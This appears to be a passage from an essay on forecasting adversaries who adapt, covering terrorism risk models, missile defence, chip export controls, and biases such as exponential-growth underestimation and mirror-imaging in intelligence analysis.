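If the attack probabilities stay fixed, fully protecting A cuts this to 16. If the attacker sees the protection and switches to B, the loss is 80. The protection is then worth only 16, but a defender who relied on the fixed probabilities would value it at 80 and consider 50 a good price.

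In this case a defender using fixed probabilities still protects the right target, since protecting B would leave A open to a loss of 100. But fixed probabilities lead to the wrong allocation if the defender can divide the budget. Suppose that spending a share *x* on A removes that share of A's potential loss, and spending the remaining 1 − *x* on B does the same there. With fixed probabilities, money always does more good at A, so A would get all of it. An attacker who can see the defences will instead choose the target with the larger remaining loss, which is 100(1 − *x*) at A and 80*x* at B. The defender does best by making the two equal, which means spending five-ninths of the budget on A.

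| Defence | Expected loss, fixed probabilities | Loss if the attacker looks first and picks the costlier target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 100 |
| Everything on A | 16 | 80 |
| Everything on B | 80 | 100 |
| Five-ninths on A, four-ninths on B | 44 | 44 |

Dividing the defence looks nearly three times as bad as protecting A alone if the probabilities are fixed, but it is almost twice as good against an attacker who responds.

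### What the attacker can find out

Keeping the defences secret doesn't fully solve the problem, because attackers can also research their own plans. Brown and Cox give an example with two ports. At first everyone believes that an attack on port A has a 30% chance of succeeding and an attack on port B a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the death toll to 100,000 at one port or to 200,000 at both.

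The attacker wants only to succeed, so an analyst who stops here will expect an attack on B and defend B. But suppose the attacker can first find out whether the plan for B would work. There is a 40% chance that it would not, in which case the attacker tries A. Expected deaths are then 0.6 × 100,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000, or 180,000, if only B is defended, and 144,000 if both ports are.

| What the attacker can find out | Expected deaths, B defended | Expected deaths, both partly protected |
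|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether the attack on B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each attack would work (choosing A if both would) | 342,000 | 144,000 |

If the defender doesn't know which row applies, Brown and Cox recommend *robust optimisation*, which here means choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case figure. That defence is partial protection for both ports, but it doubles the expected deaths if the attacker can't find out anything.

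The defender doesn't need to know everything the attacker might learn from research, only whether it could change the attacker's choice between A and B. If research could move the chance of a successful attack only to 40% or 80% for B, and only to 25% or 35% for A, B would always look better to the attacker, and defending B alone would be right.

Brown and Cox also say that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans, because the attacker will then call off attacks that would fail. Their figures don't support this. Compared with no research, the chance of an attack falls from 100% to 72%, but the chance that an attack succeeds rises from 60% to 100%, so the overall chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%.

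Past attacks can mislead a defender as well. In another invented example, 46% of attacks of type A have succeeded and only 11% of attacks of type B, so type A looks like the one to guard against. The attacker knows that two kinds of people carried them out:

| Attackers | Type A: successes / attempts | Type B: successes / attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 / 1,000 (50%) | 10 / 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 / 100 (5%) | 100 / 1,000 (10%) |
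| All | 505 / 1,100 (46%) | 110 / 1,011 (11%) |

Type B is easier for both groups. It looks harder overall only because ordinary attackers made nearly all of the attempts. If better defences against type A pushed everyone into type B, and these rates held, the same 2,111 attempts would produce about 1,030 successes instead of 615. The elite group's 91% is based on only 11 attempts, so a real analyst should be wary of it. But the defender in this example has no reason to look at the groups separately, because the combined figures look like plenty of data.

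### The case for keeping attack probabilities

DHS disputed parts of the Council's report, and some risk analysts thought the committee had gone too far. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, accept that terrorists adapt. They propose asking experts to estimate probabilities given existing defences and whatever is known about terrorists' intentions, then to estimate them again after any new defence. In the two-target example, the experts would move nearly all of the probability from A to B once A was protected, and the calculation would give the correct loss of 80.

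They also argue that numbers prevent misunderstandings. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, told the State Department that he meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour. The department had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

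Ezell and colleagues doubt that defenders can usually tell whether terrorists have noticed a new defence or changed their plans because of it. They therefore suggest showing officials the revised risks alongside the baseline. This is a reasonable worry about models in which the attacker always notices and makes the best choice.

Their procedure works only if the experts revise their probabilities for every option under consideration before the defender buys anything. A government deciding whether to buy each of ten defences has 1,024 possible combinations. No panel will produce 1,024 careful sets of attack probabilities, so a model has to calculate most of them. But the model still depends on judgements about what the attackers want and know, and much of that information will come from the same experts. The practical disagreement is over whether to ask them what the attacker will do, or to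 ask about the attacker's aims and options and calculate the attacker's actions from those.

### Defender, attacker, defender

Gregory Parnell, who had chaired the Council's committee, favoured working it out. Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2010), in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, compare the standard method with a *defender–attacker–defender model*, which has three steps:

1. The defender invests, for example by stockpiling an anthrax vaccine.
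2. The attacker sees the investment and chooses the attack that will do the most damage.
3. The defender limits the damage with whatever is already in place.

Analysts solve the model backwards. For each combination of investment *d* and attack *a*, they find the response *m* that leaves the smallest loss *L*. Then they find the worst attack against each investment, and finally the investment whose worst attack is least bad:

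$$\min_d\;\max_a\;\min_m\;L(d,a,m)$$

Brown, Carlyle and Wood (2008), in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, give a small example with made-up damage figures. With a budget of 3, the defender can buy nothing, option 1 for 2 or option 2 for 3. If the defender identifies the attack in time to choose the best response, the losses are:

| Investment | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Worst case |
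|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Option 1 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Option 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Under the model, the defender should choose option 2, but an analyst who assigned fixed probabilities to the attacks might choose option 1. If experts gave attack 2 a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, option 1 would have an expected loss of 5.6 and look slightly better than option 2. If the defender then chose option 1, the attacker would use attack 1 and cause a loss of 9. Brown and colleagues cautiously assume that the defender cannot identify the attack in time and has to divide the response between two measures, which raises option 2's worst-case loss to 6.5.

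Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* (2009) quotes Parnell and colleagues as saying that probabilistic risk assessment still has an important role in assessing attackers' capabilities, targets' vulnerabilities and the consequences of attacks. Event trees can supply the loss figures in the table, and the only change is that the attacker's choice becomes a result instead of an input.

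The three researchers also said that the model needed no major research programme on adversaries, only a willingness to change perspective. That seems optimistic, because with 20 possible investments and 28 biological agents, analysts need 560 loss figures before they consider any responses. They also need to know what the attacker is trying to achieve. They usually assume that the attacker wants to maximise whatever the defender wants to minimise. The National Academies chapter points out that this is a safe error, since the defender does better than predicted if the assumption is wrong. But the defender can still waste money on stopping attacks that nobody wants to make.

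An incomplete list of attacks is more dangerous. Suppose nobody thought of a fourth attack, which would cause a loss of 4 under option 1 and 10 under option 2. Option 2 still comes out best in the model, with a worst case of 6. Its actual worst case is 10, and option 1 would have been the better choice. A list drawn up for Pearl Harbor in early 1941 would probably have left out torpedoes that worked in 40 feet of water. The calculation can't reveal such an omission, and choosing the best defence against the listed attacks may push the attacker towards an unlisted one.

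The Council's committee suggested *red teaming*, in which people play the attackers and try to win. It noted that the largest US terrorism exercise at the time had only rehearsed responses to attacks scripted in advance. Red teaming is a fairly cheap way to find attack options missing from a list, but it can't show that the list is complete or how to divide a budget among the defences.

### Estimating how an attacker will choose

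*Adversarial risk analysis* still assumes that attackers pursue aims, but not that the defender knows exactly what those aims are. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, criticise standard game theory for assuming that each side knows the other's preferences and beliefs, which terrorists and governments both try to hide. In their method, the defender assigns probabilities to what an attacker might value and believe. A computer uses these probabilities to generate thousands of possible attackers and finds each one's best choice. If 75% choose a certain attack, its probability is 0.75. The defender then picks the option with the best expected result.

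In one example, the US must decide whether to put undercover marshals on every flight, and terrorists must decide whether to attempt a hijacking without knowing what the US chose. The US thinks there is an 80% chance of facing one class of attacker and a 20% chance of facing another. In the simulation, 84% of the first class and 39% of the second attempt a hijacking, so the overall probability of an attempt is about 75%. Given that probability, using marshals scores 74.0 on average and not using them scores 45.9, on a scale where 100 is the best outcome for the US.

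If the probability of a hijacking attempt is *p*, the marshals score 80 − 8*p* and doing without them scores 100 − 72*p*, so marshals are better whenever *p* exceeds about 0.31. A defender confident that *p* was above that threshold could have chosen marshals without estimating *p* exactly or running the simulation. Calculating such a threshold first would show which parts of an attacker model are worth developing.

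In the two-target example, the method would assign a probability *q* to the attacker noticing A's protection, instead of treating it as certain. The expected loss is then 80*q* + 16(1 − *q*), or 48 if *q* is one half. Protection costing 50 would be worth buying only if *q* were below about 0.47. This handles the doubt that Ezell and colleagues raised better than choosing between a baseline of 16 and a revised figure of 80.

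A harder problem is that the attacker's choice may depend on what the attacker expects the defender to do, which depends on what the defender expects of the attacker, and so on. Rios and Rios Insua model these expectations for as many levels as the defender has useful information. For the next level, they use a probability distribution that assumes little or nothing, and check whether changing it alters the recommendation.

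Their second example shows how a defender can benefit from a good guess about an opponent's beliefs. A defender has secretly divided resources equally between two sites and can visibly move some from one to the other. The defender thinks the attacker overestimates the protection at site 1. In the model, the defender's best choice is to move 15% of the total from site 1 to site 2, and there is a 94% chance that the attacker will still choose site 2, which is now better protected. The attack's chance of success falls from 50% to about 37%. But if the defender is wrong about the attacker's beliefs and the attack comes at site 1, it has a 65% chance of succeeding.

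Rios and Rios Insua assume that attackers choose whatever best serves their aims, and cite research suggesting that terrorists tend to behave this way. They acknowledge that a realistic problem, with hundreds of possible decisions and several kinds of adversary, could become impossible to compute without simplification. The simulated attackers also choose only from the options that the defender has listed, so they cannot use a new weapon, however much uncertainty about their aims the model includes.

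Nobody has shown that any of these methods predicts attacks well. Brown and Cox complain that DHS never validated its experts' probabilities, but they and the other critics use invented examples. Brown and colleagues say that more than a hundred studies of vulnerable infrastructure support their approach. Such studies can find weak points in a power grid, but they don't show whether attackers would choose those points. *Danger Zone*, a later overview from West Point's counterterrorism centre, describes terrorism risk assessment as still fragmented in theory and practice.

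### The last move in missile defence

Long before DHS existed, physicists and strategists argued about opponents who respond. In *York Testifies on ABM*, York (1969) used the phrase "Fallacy of the Last Move" before a House subcommittee considering Safeguard, a system of interceptors to protect American missile silos. Supporters said a purely defensive system could not drive the arms race. York answered that this would be true only if deploying it were the last move anyone made.

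He expected cautious analysts on both sides to assume the worst. Soviet analysts would assume that Safeguard worked, and their government would add to its offensive forces. American analysts would assume that Safeguard didn't work, and would look for other ways to protect or replace the missiles. The interceptors would therefore lead both countries to build more weapons. Defender–attacker–defender models also plan for the worst case, which is sensible for a government facing terrorists. But if two rival states both plan this way, each may create the threat that the other feared.

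York (1970), in *Herbert York's statement to Subcommittee on Arms Control, under Senate Foreign Relations*, drew his evidence from the previous decade. He counted about 70 Soviet interceptors around Moscow. The United States had responded by planning the multiple-warhead missiles that Nitze later described, which would add a net total of around 5,000 warheads. If every interceptor had destroyed one warhead, they would have stopped 1.4% of the increase. The Soviet Union then began testing its own multiple warheads, and American officials cited these as a reason to build Safeguard.

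York's history also explains how the American response could be ready so early. In 1958, a Pentagon committee listed multiple warheads among the ways to defeat a missile defence, years before the United States decided to deploy them. According to York, the early work came mainly from a contest between American missile designers and the Americans designing defences against missiles. Soviet planners who looked only at deployed American weapons would have missed a countermeasure that American engineers were already developing.

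York's forecast about Safeguard never got a full test. A 1972 treaty strictly limited both countries' missile defences. Safeguard's only completed site became fully operational in September 1975, and Congress voted almost immediately to close it.

### Did chip export controls assume a last move?

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips for training AI. The Last Word on Nothing presents the restrictions as a modern case of the fallacy. Its evidence is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which attracted worldwide attention in early 2025 with a model that performed about as well as leading American ones. DeepSeek had used 2,048 Nvidia chips and spent $5.6 million, while Meta had used 16,000 newer chips and spent $60 million on one of its models. The article attributes most of the difference to inventive software.

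The comparison understates what it cost DeepSeek to get round the controls. The $5.6 million covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. The chips were H800s, not simply old ones. Nvidia had designed them for Chinese customers by slowing the connections between chips enough to satisfy the 2022 rules. This is still evidence that the first rules were easy to evade, but much of the adaptation came from an American supplier and was legal.

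US officials extended the restrictions to the H800 in October 2023, more than a year before DeepSeek became famous, so by then, at least, they did not regard the original restrictions as final. DeepSeek's success can't show what they expected in 2022, because a government can foresee a response and still judge a measure worthwhile.

A successful response does not prove that the controls failed. Ukraine's air defences remained valuable after Russia launched more drones. What DeepSeek built should be compared with what it would have built if it could have bought any chips it wanted. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But scarce chips also gave Chinese developers a strong reason to write more efficient software, and they would keep that skill if the controls ended. American developers benefited too, because they could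 copy the methods DeepSeek published and run them on more chips.

It would be fair to accuse officials of a last-move fallacy if they imposed the 2022 rules without considering how Nvidia and Chinese companies might respond. If they considered smuggling, stockpiling and Chinese-made chips but overlooked better software, their mistake was an incomplete list of responses, and a defender–attacker–defender model built from that list would also have omitted better software.

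## Why experts and institutions make the error

Officials who overlook an adversary's response, such as better software, may have reasoned badly, or their institution may give them little reason to look for it. Psychologists have tested several errors of reasoning in controlled experiments. The evidence about institutions comes mostly from case histories and participants' recollections. It is harder to interpret because an explanation that fits a famous failure may also fit many forgotten successes.

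### Guessing at exponential growth

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed students at Penn State University a pollution index that read 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 for 1970 to 1974, and asked them for an intuitive prediction for 1979. The index grew by a factor of about 2.7 each year, so the correct answer was about 22,000. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of the participants gave estimates below half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it.

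Wagenaar and Sagaria could describe the answers with a simple formula, which a follow-up experiment, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, restates. If a quantity really grows by a factor of $e^{b}$ in each period, people extend it as if the factor were

$$\alpha e^{\beta b}$$

where *α* is 1 or slightly more and *β* is typically below 0.2. In the pollution example *b* is 1. Someone with *α* at 1 and *β* at 0.2 would carry the last figure forward at 22% a year and predict about 400. Even a straight line through the last two points gives 613. As the follow-up's title indicates, people did no better with more data.

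People judge exponential change better when the numbers shrink. Inverting a growing series makes it shrink, as when people per hectare becomes hectares per person. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar) found that this reduced the error considerably, though only about a quarter of the people who worked with numbers answered correctly. People have no general difficulty extending a trend. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people with scatterplots and found that they extended straight lines accurately but underestimated noisy exponential curves.

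Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, tested people who had heard a great deal about exponential growth because of the pandemic. On 25 and 26 March 2020, they questioned 227 people, nearly all students at Swiss universities, excluding those who studied mathematics, science or engineering. Participants estimated how many infections a country with 974 would have in 30 days. One group read a daily growth rate and the other the equivalent doubling time.

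| Growth as described | Correct answer | Median guess | Share guessing too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | About 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | About 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| 9% a day | About 13,000 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubling every 8 days | About 13,000 | 15,000 | 41% |

The median guess in the first row corresponds to growth of about 9.5% a day, which makes *β* about 0.4. Restating the same growth as a doubling time raised the median 17-fold. The median in the last row is slightly too high, so people don't underestimate every exponential process. Most people in both groups also greatly underestimated how many infections the country could avoid by slowing growth from the faster rate to the slower one. The correct number is about 985,000. A government that made the same mistake would undervalue acting early.

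Most of the students knew about the bias. When Schonger and Sele asked how others had answered the question about fast growth, 83% of the growth-rate group and 91% of the doubling-time group said most people's answers were too low. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* notes that this knowledge did not protect the students from the bias.

Forecasting in steps helped more. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three studies of Americans from the same month. In the first, participants guessed the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and so underestimated the growth by 45.7%. In the third, everyone learned the current total and that it was doubling every three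 days, then forecast the total 15 days later, when five doublings would have multiplied it by 32. Participants who first wrote down an estimate for every third day gave final forecasts 173% higher than those who answered straight away, and they were more supportive of social distancing. Their forecasts were not necessarily more accurate, since an epidemic may slow down before the fifth doubling. Most real growth slows eventually, and some psychologists suspect people underestimate exponential series because they have learned to expect this.

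Exponential growth bias is well established for intuitive guesses, but it may explain few of the experts' errors in this field. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* notes that researchers have found it even among people with an advanced mathematical education. But Schonger and Sele asked people not to use calculators, whereas a virologist or a missile analyst can use one. The virologists of March 2020 made a static forecast, a mistake that correct arithmetic would not have fixed. The bias seems more likely to mislead a minister or a voter who must quickly grasp what someone else's growth rate implies.

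### How far ahead people think

A forecaster also has to judge how well the opponent reasons. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, studied this with groups of 15 to 18 people who each chose a number from 0 to 100. Whoever came closest to a fixed fraction of the group's average won about $13. When the fraction is two-thirds, a player who thinks the others will choose at random expects an average of 50 and chooses 33. A player who expects everyone else to reason that way chooses 22, and one who expects them to choose 22 chooses 15. If everyone continues this reasoning without limit, they all choose 0.

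In the first round of the games where the fraction was a half or two-thirds, nobody chose 0 and only 6% chose a number below 10. Nearly half of the choices were close to the numbers that one or two steps of the reasoning above would give, and at most a tenth reflected three or more steps.

People therefore reason only a few steps ahead, but that doesn't mean they underestimate their opponents. The average in the two-thirds games was about 37, so the best choice was 25, and about a quarter of the players chose a number near it. Someone who chose 0 would have lost by overestimating how far ahead the others would reason.

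Nagel's groups played four rounds and saw all the choices after each one, so the results also show how well a static forecast would have done. A player who makes a static forecast expects the group to repeat its last average, and chooses two-thirds of it. A player who expects the others to do this chooses two-thirds of their choice, or four-ninths of the last average. The table compares both choices with the actual target in the two-thirds groups whose averages fell the slowest and the fastest.

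| Group and round | Static forecast | One step further ahead | Actual target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest, round 2 | 26.5 | 17.6 | 19.1 |
| Slowest, round 3 | 19.1 | 12.7 | 13.5 |
| Slowest, round 4 | 13.5 | 9.0 | 11.1 |
| Fastest, round 2 | 25.1 | 16.8 | 13.5 |
| Fastest, round 3 | 13.5 | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| Fastest, round 4 | 6.7 | 4.4 | 2.1 |

The static forecast is always too high, by a factor of three in the last row. A forecast that looks one step further ahead is slightly too low for the slow group and too high for the fast one. In every later round of the two-thirds games, players most often looked this one step further ahead, while the share of choices near the static forecast fell from 21% in round two to 10% in round four. Players did not think further ahead with practice, but most of them allowed for adaptation, at least when they got complete feedback within minutes.

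The two-player game is a cleaner test of reasoning because beliefs about the opponent don't matter. The target is always below the midpoint of the two numbers, so the lower number wins and 0 can never lose. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played two such games, and only six chose 0 in both.

The same students also played three-player games. Their average choice was 29 against two other students and 23 against two AI chatbots. Many who chose 0 against the chatbots said they expected the machines to reason well or to cooperate. Both chatbots, early models by current standards, had chosen 50. The students had overestimated these opponents, but this did not hurt their results, because any number below 50 would have won.

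### Mirror-imaging

A foreign government may want something that a forecaster would never think worth the risk. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book for CIA analysts, defines *mirror-imaging* as filling gaps in one's knowledge by assuming that the other side will act as one's own country would in its place. In 1977, US agencies had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts, especially those who knew least about the country, tended to dismiss the evidence on the grounds that South Africa had no enemy against whom a nuclear weapon would be useful. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the agencies' later failure to predict India's nuclear tests, blamed an "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set".

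American officials made a similar judgement about Japan in 1941. Johnson and Madin quote the intelligence historian David Kahn, who wrote that the Americans thought it would be national suicide for Japan to start a war with a far stronger power. Kahn also thought that racism led them to underrate Japan's abilities, which is a separate mistake from misreading its aims.

Jack Davis, who had worked at the CIA for half a century, thought the charge of mirror-imaging was often too simple. In *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Analysts*, Davis (2008) points out that the analysts who misjudged the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1962 had spent years studying his behavior, but went wrong when they filled the remaining gaps with what seemed sensible to them. Khrushchev thought putting missiles in Cuba was less dangerous to his own position than refusing his military's demands to reduce the American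 nuclear lead by costlier means. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, went to war in 1973 because he believed he would lose power if he didn't.

Mirror-imaging can also make an opponent look more dangerous than it is. In 2002 Saddam Hussein left it unclear whether Iraq had chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Davis says Saddam was more afraid of Iran learning that he had none than of what the Americans might conclude. An analyst who expected a leader without such weapons to want to prove it would have taken Saddam's ambiguity as a sign that he had them.

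These examples all come from failures, and nobody seems to have counted how often the same reasoning gives the right answer. Heuer concedes that an analyst with no insight into another government may have to reason this way, but advises putting little confidence in the result.

### Ruling out the known routes

In 1973 American and Israeli analysts believed that Egypt would not attack for several years, until it had rebuilt the air force that Israel had all but destroyed in 1967. They were right about the air force, but Sadat planned to hold off Israeli aircraft with Soviet surface-to-air missiles instead. Davis adds that Egypt deliberately encouraged the belief that it couldn't fight without more planes. Monsanto's scientists made a similar mistake in 1997, when they concentrated on how hard it was to change one enzyme.

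An experiment suggests why such a gap is easy to miss. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people diagrams that sorted the possible reasons why a car fails to start into branches. They varied what the diagrams included and found that people were quite insensitive to what was missing. People also judged a cause more important when the diagram split it into two branches. Nobody in the experiment was judging an opponent, but the results suggest that a detailed list of an opponent's options will look more complete than it is. A model with a fixed list of attacks may look too complete for the same reason.

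A short calculation shows how much doubt should remain. Suppose a defender thinks there is a 40% chance that at least one known route would work and, independently, a 30% chance that some unknown route would. The chance that the opponent has a way through is then

$$1-(0.6\times0.7)=0.58$$

If the defender rules out every known route, the opponent's chance of success only falls to 30%. It may then rise, because the opponent will put all its effort into looking for unknown routes. The 30% is a guess, but a forecaster who leaves it out is implicitly guessing zero.

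### When nothing has happened yet

Forecasters often take comfort from a clean record. Suppose there have been *n* independent exposures without a single case of harm, and that each carries the same probability *p*. The probability of such a record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest value of *p* that would still produce it at least 5% of the time is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

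In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule, for *n* above 30, to fellow surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications.

If 1,000 sprayed fields have produced no resistant weeds, the risk per field could still be as high as 0.3%. Over the next 10,000 fields, that rate would produce 30 cases on average. The answer is the same for any initial number of fields *n*, because 10*n* × 3/*n* is always 30. A company that plans to expand its product's use tenfold therefore can't conclude from a clean record that it will see few cases of resistance.

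Thirty is an upper limit, and a forecast also requires a view of how likely each value of *p* was before the record began. If all values from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely, the chance of at least one case in the next 10*n* exposures is about 91%. Another common starting point, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on values near 0 and 1 and gives about 70%. Statisticians regard both starting points as neutral, yet the two give different answers. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* criticizes neutral starting points in general for this, and recommends using whatever else is known about the risk.

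It also warns that using the upper limit as a cautious estimate of the failure rate can backfire. Suppose an old defence has failed against 50 of 1,000 attacks and a new one has stopped all 30 it has faced. The upper limits are about 6% for the old defence and 10% for the new one, so a defender who compares them will keep the old one. But if all failure rates seemed equally likely at the start, the expected failure rate is about 3% for the new defence and 5% for the old one.

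These calculations are valid only if the next exposures are like the earlier ones. Early coronavirus genomes, for example, could not be used to put an upper limit on how often the virus would evolve to evade antibodies once most people had them. The cases must also be independent. One resistant weed can scatter seed over a whole district, so after the first case the number of cases may rise far faster than the rule allows.

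### Why deep expertise can delay a warning

Nagel's players learned their results at once, but intelligence analysts get little systematic feedback, according to Heuer. Even when a forecast comes true, they rarely know whether it did so for the reasons they gave. Experience may therefore make them more confident without making them more accurate.

Davis calls the difficulty the "paradox of expertise". Analysts who know a country well have a detailed picture of how things normally work there, and they are usually right because things usually continue as before. If a government has a 2% chance of falling in any year, an analyst who always predicts survival will be right 98% of the time but will miss the fall, the event people most need to be warned about. On 9 November 1989, CIA experts were explaining to President George H. W. Bush why the Berlin Wall was unlikely to come down soon when an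 aide suggested that he turn on the television, which was showing the Wall being opened. One senior analyst who had been wrong about eastern Europe later said that the colleagues with the deepest expertise took longest to see what was happening.

A supervisor of the CIA's Arab–Israeli military analysts told Davis about a similar delay in 1973. The team decided not to panic until it saw a certain sign. When that sign came, the team waited for another, then for a third, and by then the war had begun. Outsiders were more worried, and the chairman of the committee responsible for warnings was ready to raise the alarm in two successive weeks, but deferred to the Middle East experts both times.

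These stories are recollections of failures, so we can't use them to judge how often deferring to the experts was right. Davis thinks deferring is usually right, and agrees with those who consider an open mind "as dysfunctional as an empty mind". His preferred remedy is to make analysts write down the alternatives and state what evidence would change their minds.

### Stakes, colleagues and secrets

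Some forecasters stand to gain from a particular answer, as Monsanto's researchers did. Intelligence analysts usually have a less direct interest, but they know what their government hopes to hear. The 1962 estimate on Cuba understated the threat. Davis writes that the analysts who wrote it knew President Kennedy would welcome such a conclusion, because he wanted better relations with the Soviet Union before the 1964 election. Forty years later, the estimate on Iraq's weapons overstated the threat, and the analysts who wrote it knew that President George W. Bush wanted a strong emphasis on the threat.

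Analysts in this position tend to deny that the pressure affects them. Davis believes it often does without their noticing, and cites official inquiries, academic studies and his own experience. His evidence is reasonable, but both estimates have other explanations. In 1962, for example, the experts had also misread Khrushchev.

Colleagues can weaken an unusual forecast without intending to suppress it. Some months before the Berlin Wall fell, a CIA analyst circulated a draft arguing that the obstacles to German reunification were no longer strong enough to rule it out. Each colleague asked for small changes to correct an overstatement or a misreading. A senior reviewer then removed nearly all of the argument from the main conclusions. Davis once delayed a junior analyst's paper because it contradicted his view of the country, but his view soon proved wrong.

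The same deference can leave an exaggeration uncorrected. After the Iraq failure, one CIA weapons specialist described having accepted the senior analysts' judgement that Saddam had such weapons. The specialist examined the evidence critically but expected to find a case for each suspected weapon.

Secrecy also keeps relevant information from people who make estimates. Before April 2017, an outside expert estimating the danger from computer worms could not have accounted for the attack tools that the US National Security Agency was keeping secret. An insider who knew about the tools could not have published an estimate that included them. Secrecy can also lead outsiders to exaggerate a threat, because they know that secrets exist and may imagine worse ones, as in the rumours about 2048-bit RSA.

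Information can fail to reach decision-makers even without secrecy. Johnson and Madin observe that the people who deal with the outside world every day are often far from those who make the decisions. In 1994 customers found a flaw in Intel's Pentium processor that caused an error in about one division in nine billion. The flaw cost Intel half a billion dollars in under six weeks, and its chief executive, Andrew Grove, later wrote that he had been one of the last to understand what it meant.

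These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is much weaker than the evidence for exponential-growth bias. To test them properly, researchers would need to give the same questions to forecasters with and without a stake, or with and without access to secret information, and compare their errors over many cases.

### The price of a false alarm

Forecasters may judge a probability correctly and still fail to warn anyone. Let *F* be what a false alarm costs the forecaster in reputation or career, and *M* what a missed threat costs. A forecaster who cares only about these costs will give a warning if *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when

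$$p>\frac{F}{F+M}$$

Suppose an analyst faces 100 threats over a career, each with a 30% chance of being real. If missing a real threat is as damaging as raising a false alarm, the threshold for giving a warning is a 50% chance, so the analyst never gives one and misses about 30 real threats. If a scandal makes a miss four times as damaging as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 20%, and an analyst with the same knowledge gives 100 warnings, about 70 of them false. Critics would accuse the first analyst of complacency and the second of exaggeration, though both estimated every probability correctly.

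Seventy false alarms may even be the better result. If a missed attack does nine times as much damage as an unnecessary alert, a country should want a warning whenever the probability of an attack exceeds 10%. When forecasters state probabilities, other people can choose the threshold for a warning and check later whether the forecasters' beliefs were wrong or only their incentives.

Neither cost is easy to measure, but institutions often seem to set them badly. Johnson and Madin argue that politicians gain little from expensive preparation for a threat that voters can't see, particularly if it is likely to arrive after the next election. Davis says that CIA managers tended to reward confident predictions. He twice won recognition for correctly forecasting a military coup, but his predictions of when the soldiers would hand power back to civilians were wrong by 12 years in one case and by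 more than 20 in the other.

### Buying defences slowly

A long purchasing process turns a modest forecasting error into a large one, because planners have to specify today what a weapon must defeat years from now. If an army takes two years to update its software and the enemy changes its jamming every three months, the jamming will have changed eight times between the designers' study of it and the update's arrival. The specification then amounts to a forecast that the enemy will not change, even if everyone who signed the contract expects the enemy to adapt.

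Planners who know that adversaries adapt quickly may overcorrect. If they can't revise an order later, designing for the worst threat they can imagine is prudent. The United States did something similar when it gave its missiles multiple warheads, partly to overcome Soviet interceptors that mostly never appeared. Faster purchasing would reduce both underestimation and overcorrection, because planners could wait to see what the opponent built.

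Money also limits how far a government can act on a good forecast. Johnson and Madin cite Richard Betts, a scholar of surprise attack, who concluded in 1983 that political or financial constraints limited most of the West's options for becoming less vulnerable to surprise. An official with no budget for a response has little reason to spend time on the forecast.

### Do states adapt only after disasters?

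Johnson and Madin combine many of these causes to argue that states tend to adapt to new threats only after a disaster, because five kinds of bias favour the status quo. People react weakly to dangers they have not experienced, and they interpret new information to fit what they already believe. Leaders protect their favoured policies, bureaucracies protect their routines, and elections seldom reward preparation.

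The best evidence concerns the effect of experience on individuals. In one study, Californians were too optimistic about earthquakes until they had lived through one. In another, Israelis stayed optimistic about terrorism while the threat seemed hypothetical, but were much less so once their own group was under sustained attack. Governments may behave similarly. The political scientist Dan Reiter found that states chose alliances mainly by how well their previous choices had turned out in war, and ignored the threats they faced. That habit could make a state too relaxed or too fearful, depending on its last war.

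Johnson and Madin's historical test, based on seven turning points in US security policy, is less convincing. They call it a "minitest" and admit some partial exceptions, such as the Vietnam War, which the government did expect. They also define disaster very broadly, including the spread of communism in Asia and the events surrounding the collapse of the Soviet Union, although that collapse benefited the United States. For Kennedy's military build-up of 1961 to 1963, part of their evidence of a disaster is the Soviet missiles in Cuba. But the Americans discovered those in October 1962, when the build-up was well under way, although the Berlin crisis had begun earlier.

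Institutions sometimes adapt before a disaster. The US Air Force was monitoring for foreign nuclear tests before the first Soviet one, and NIST acted against 1024-bit keys well before the attacks of 2026. Cryptographers had a published record of how far attacks had advanced, so they did not have to persuade anyone that an attack was imminent. Johnson and Madin expect such exceptions and predict that states will do better if they are democratic, powerful, innovative and paying attention, but they do not test this prediction.

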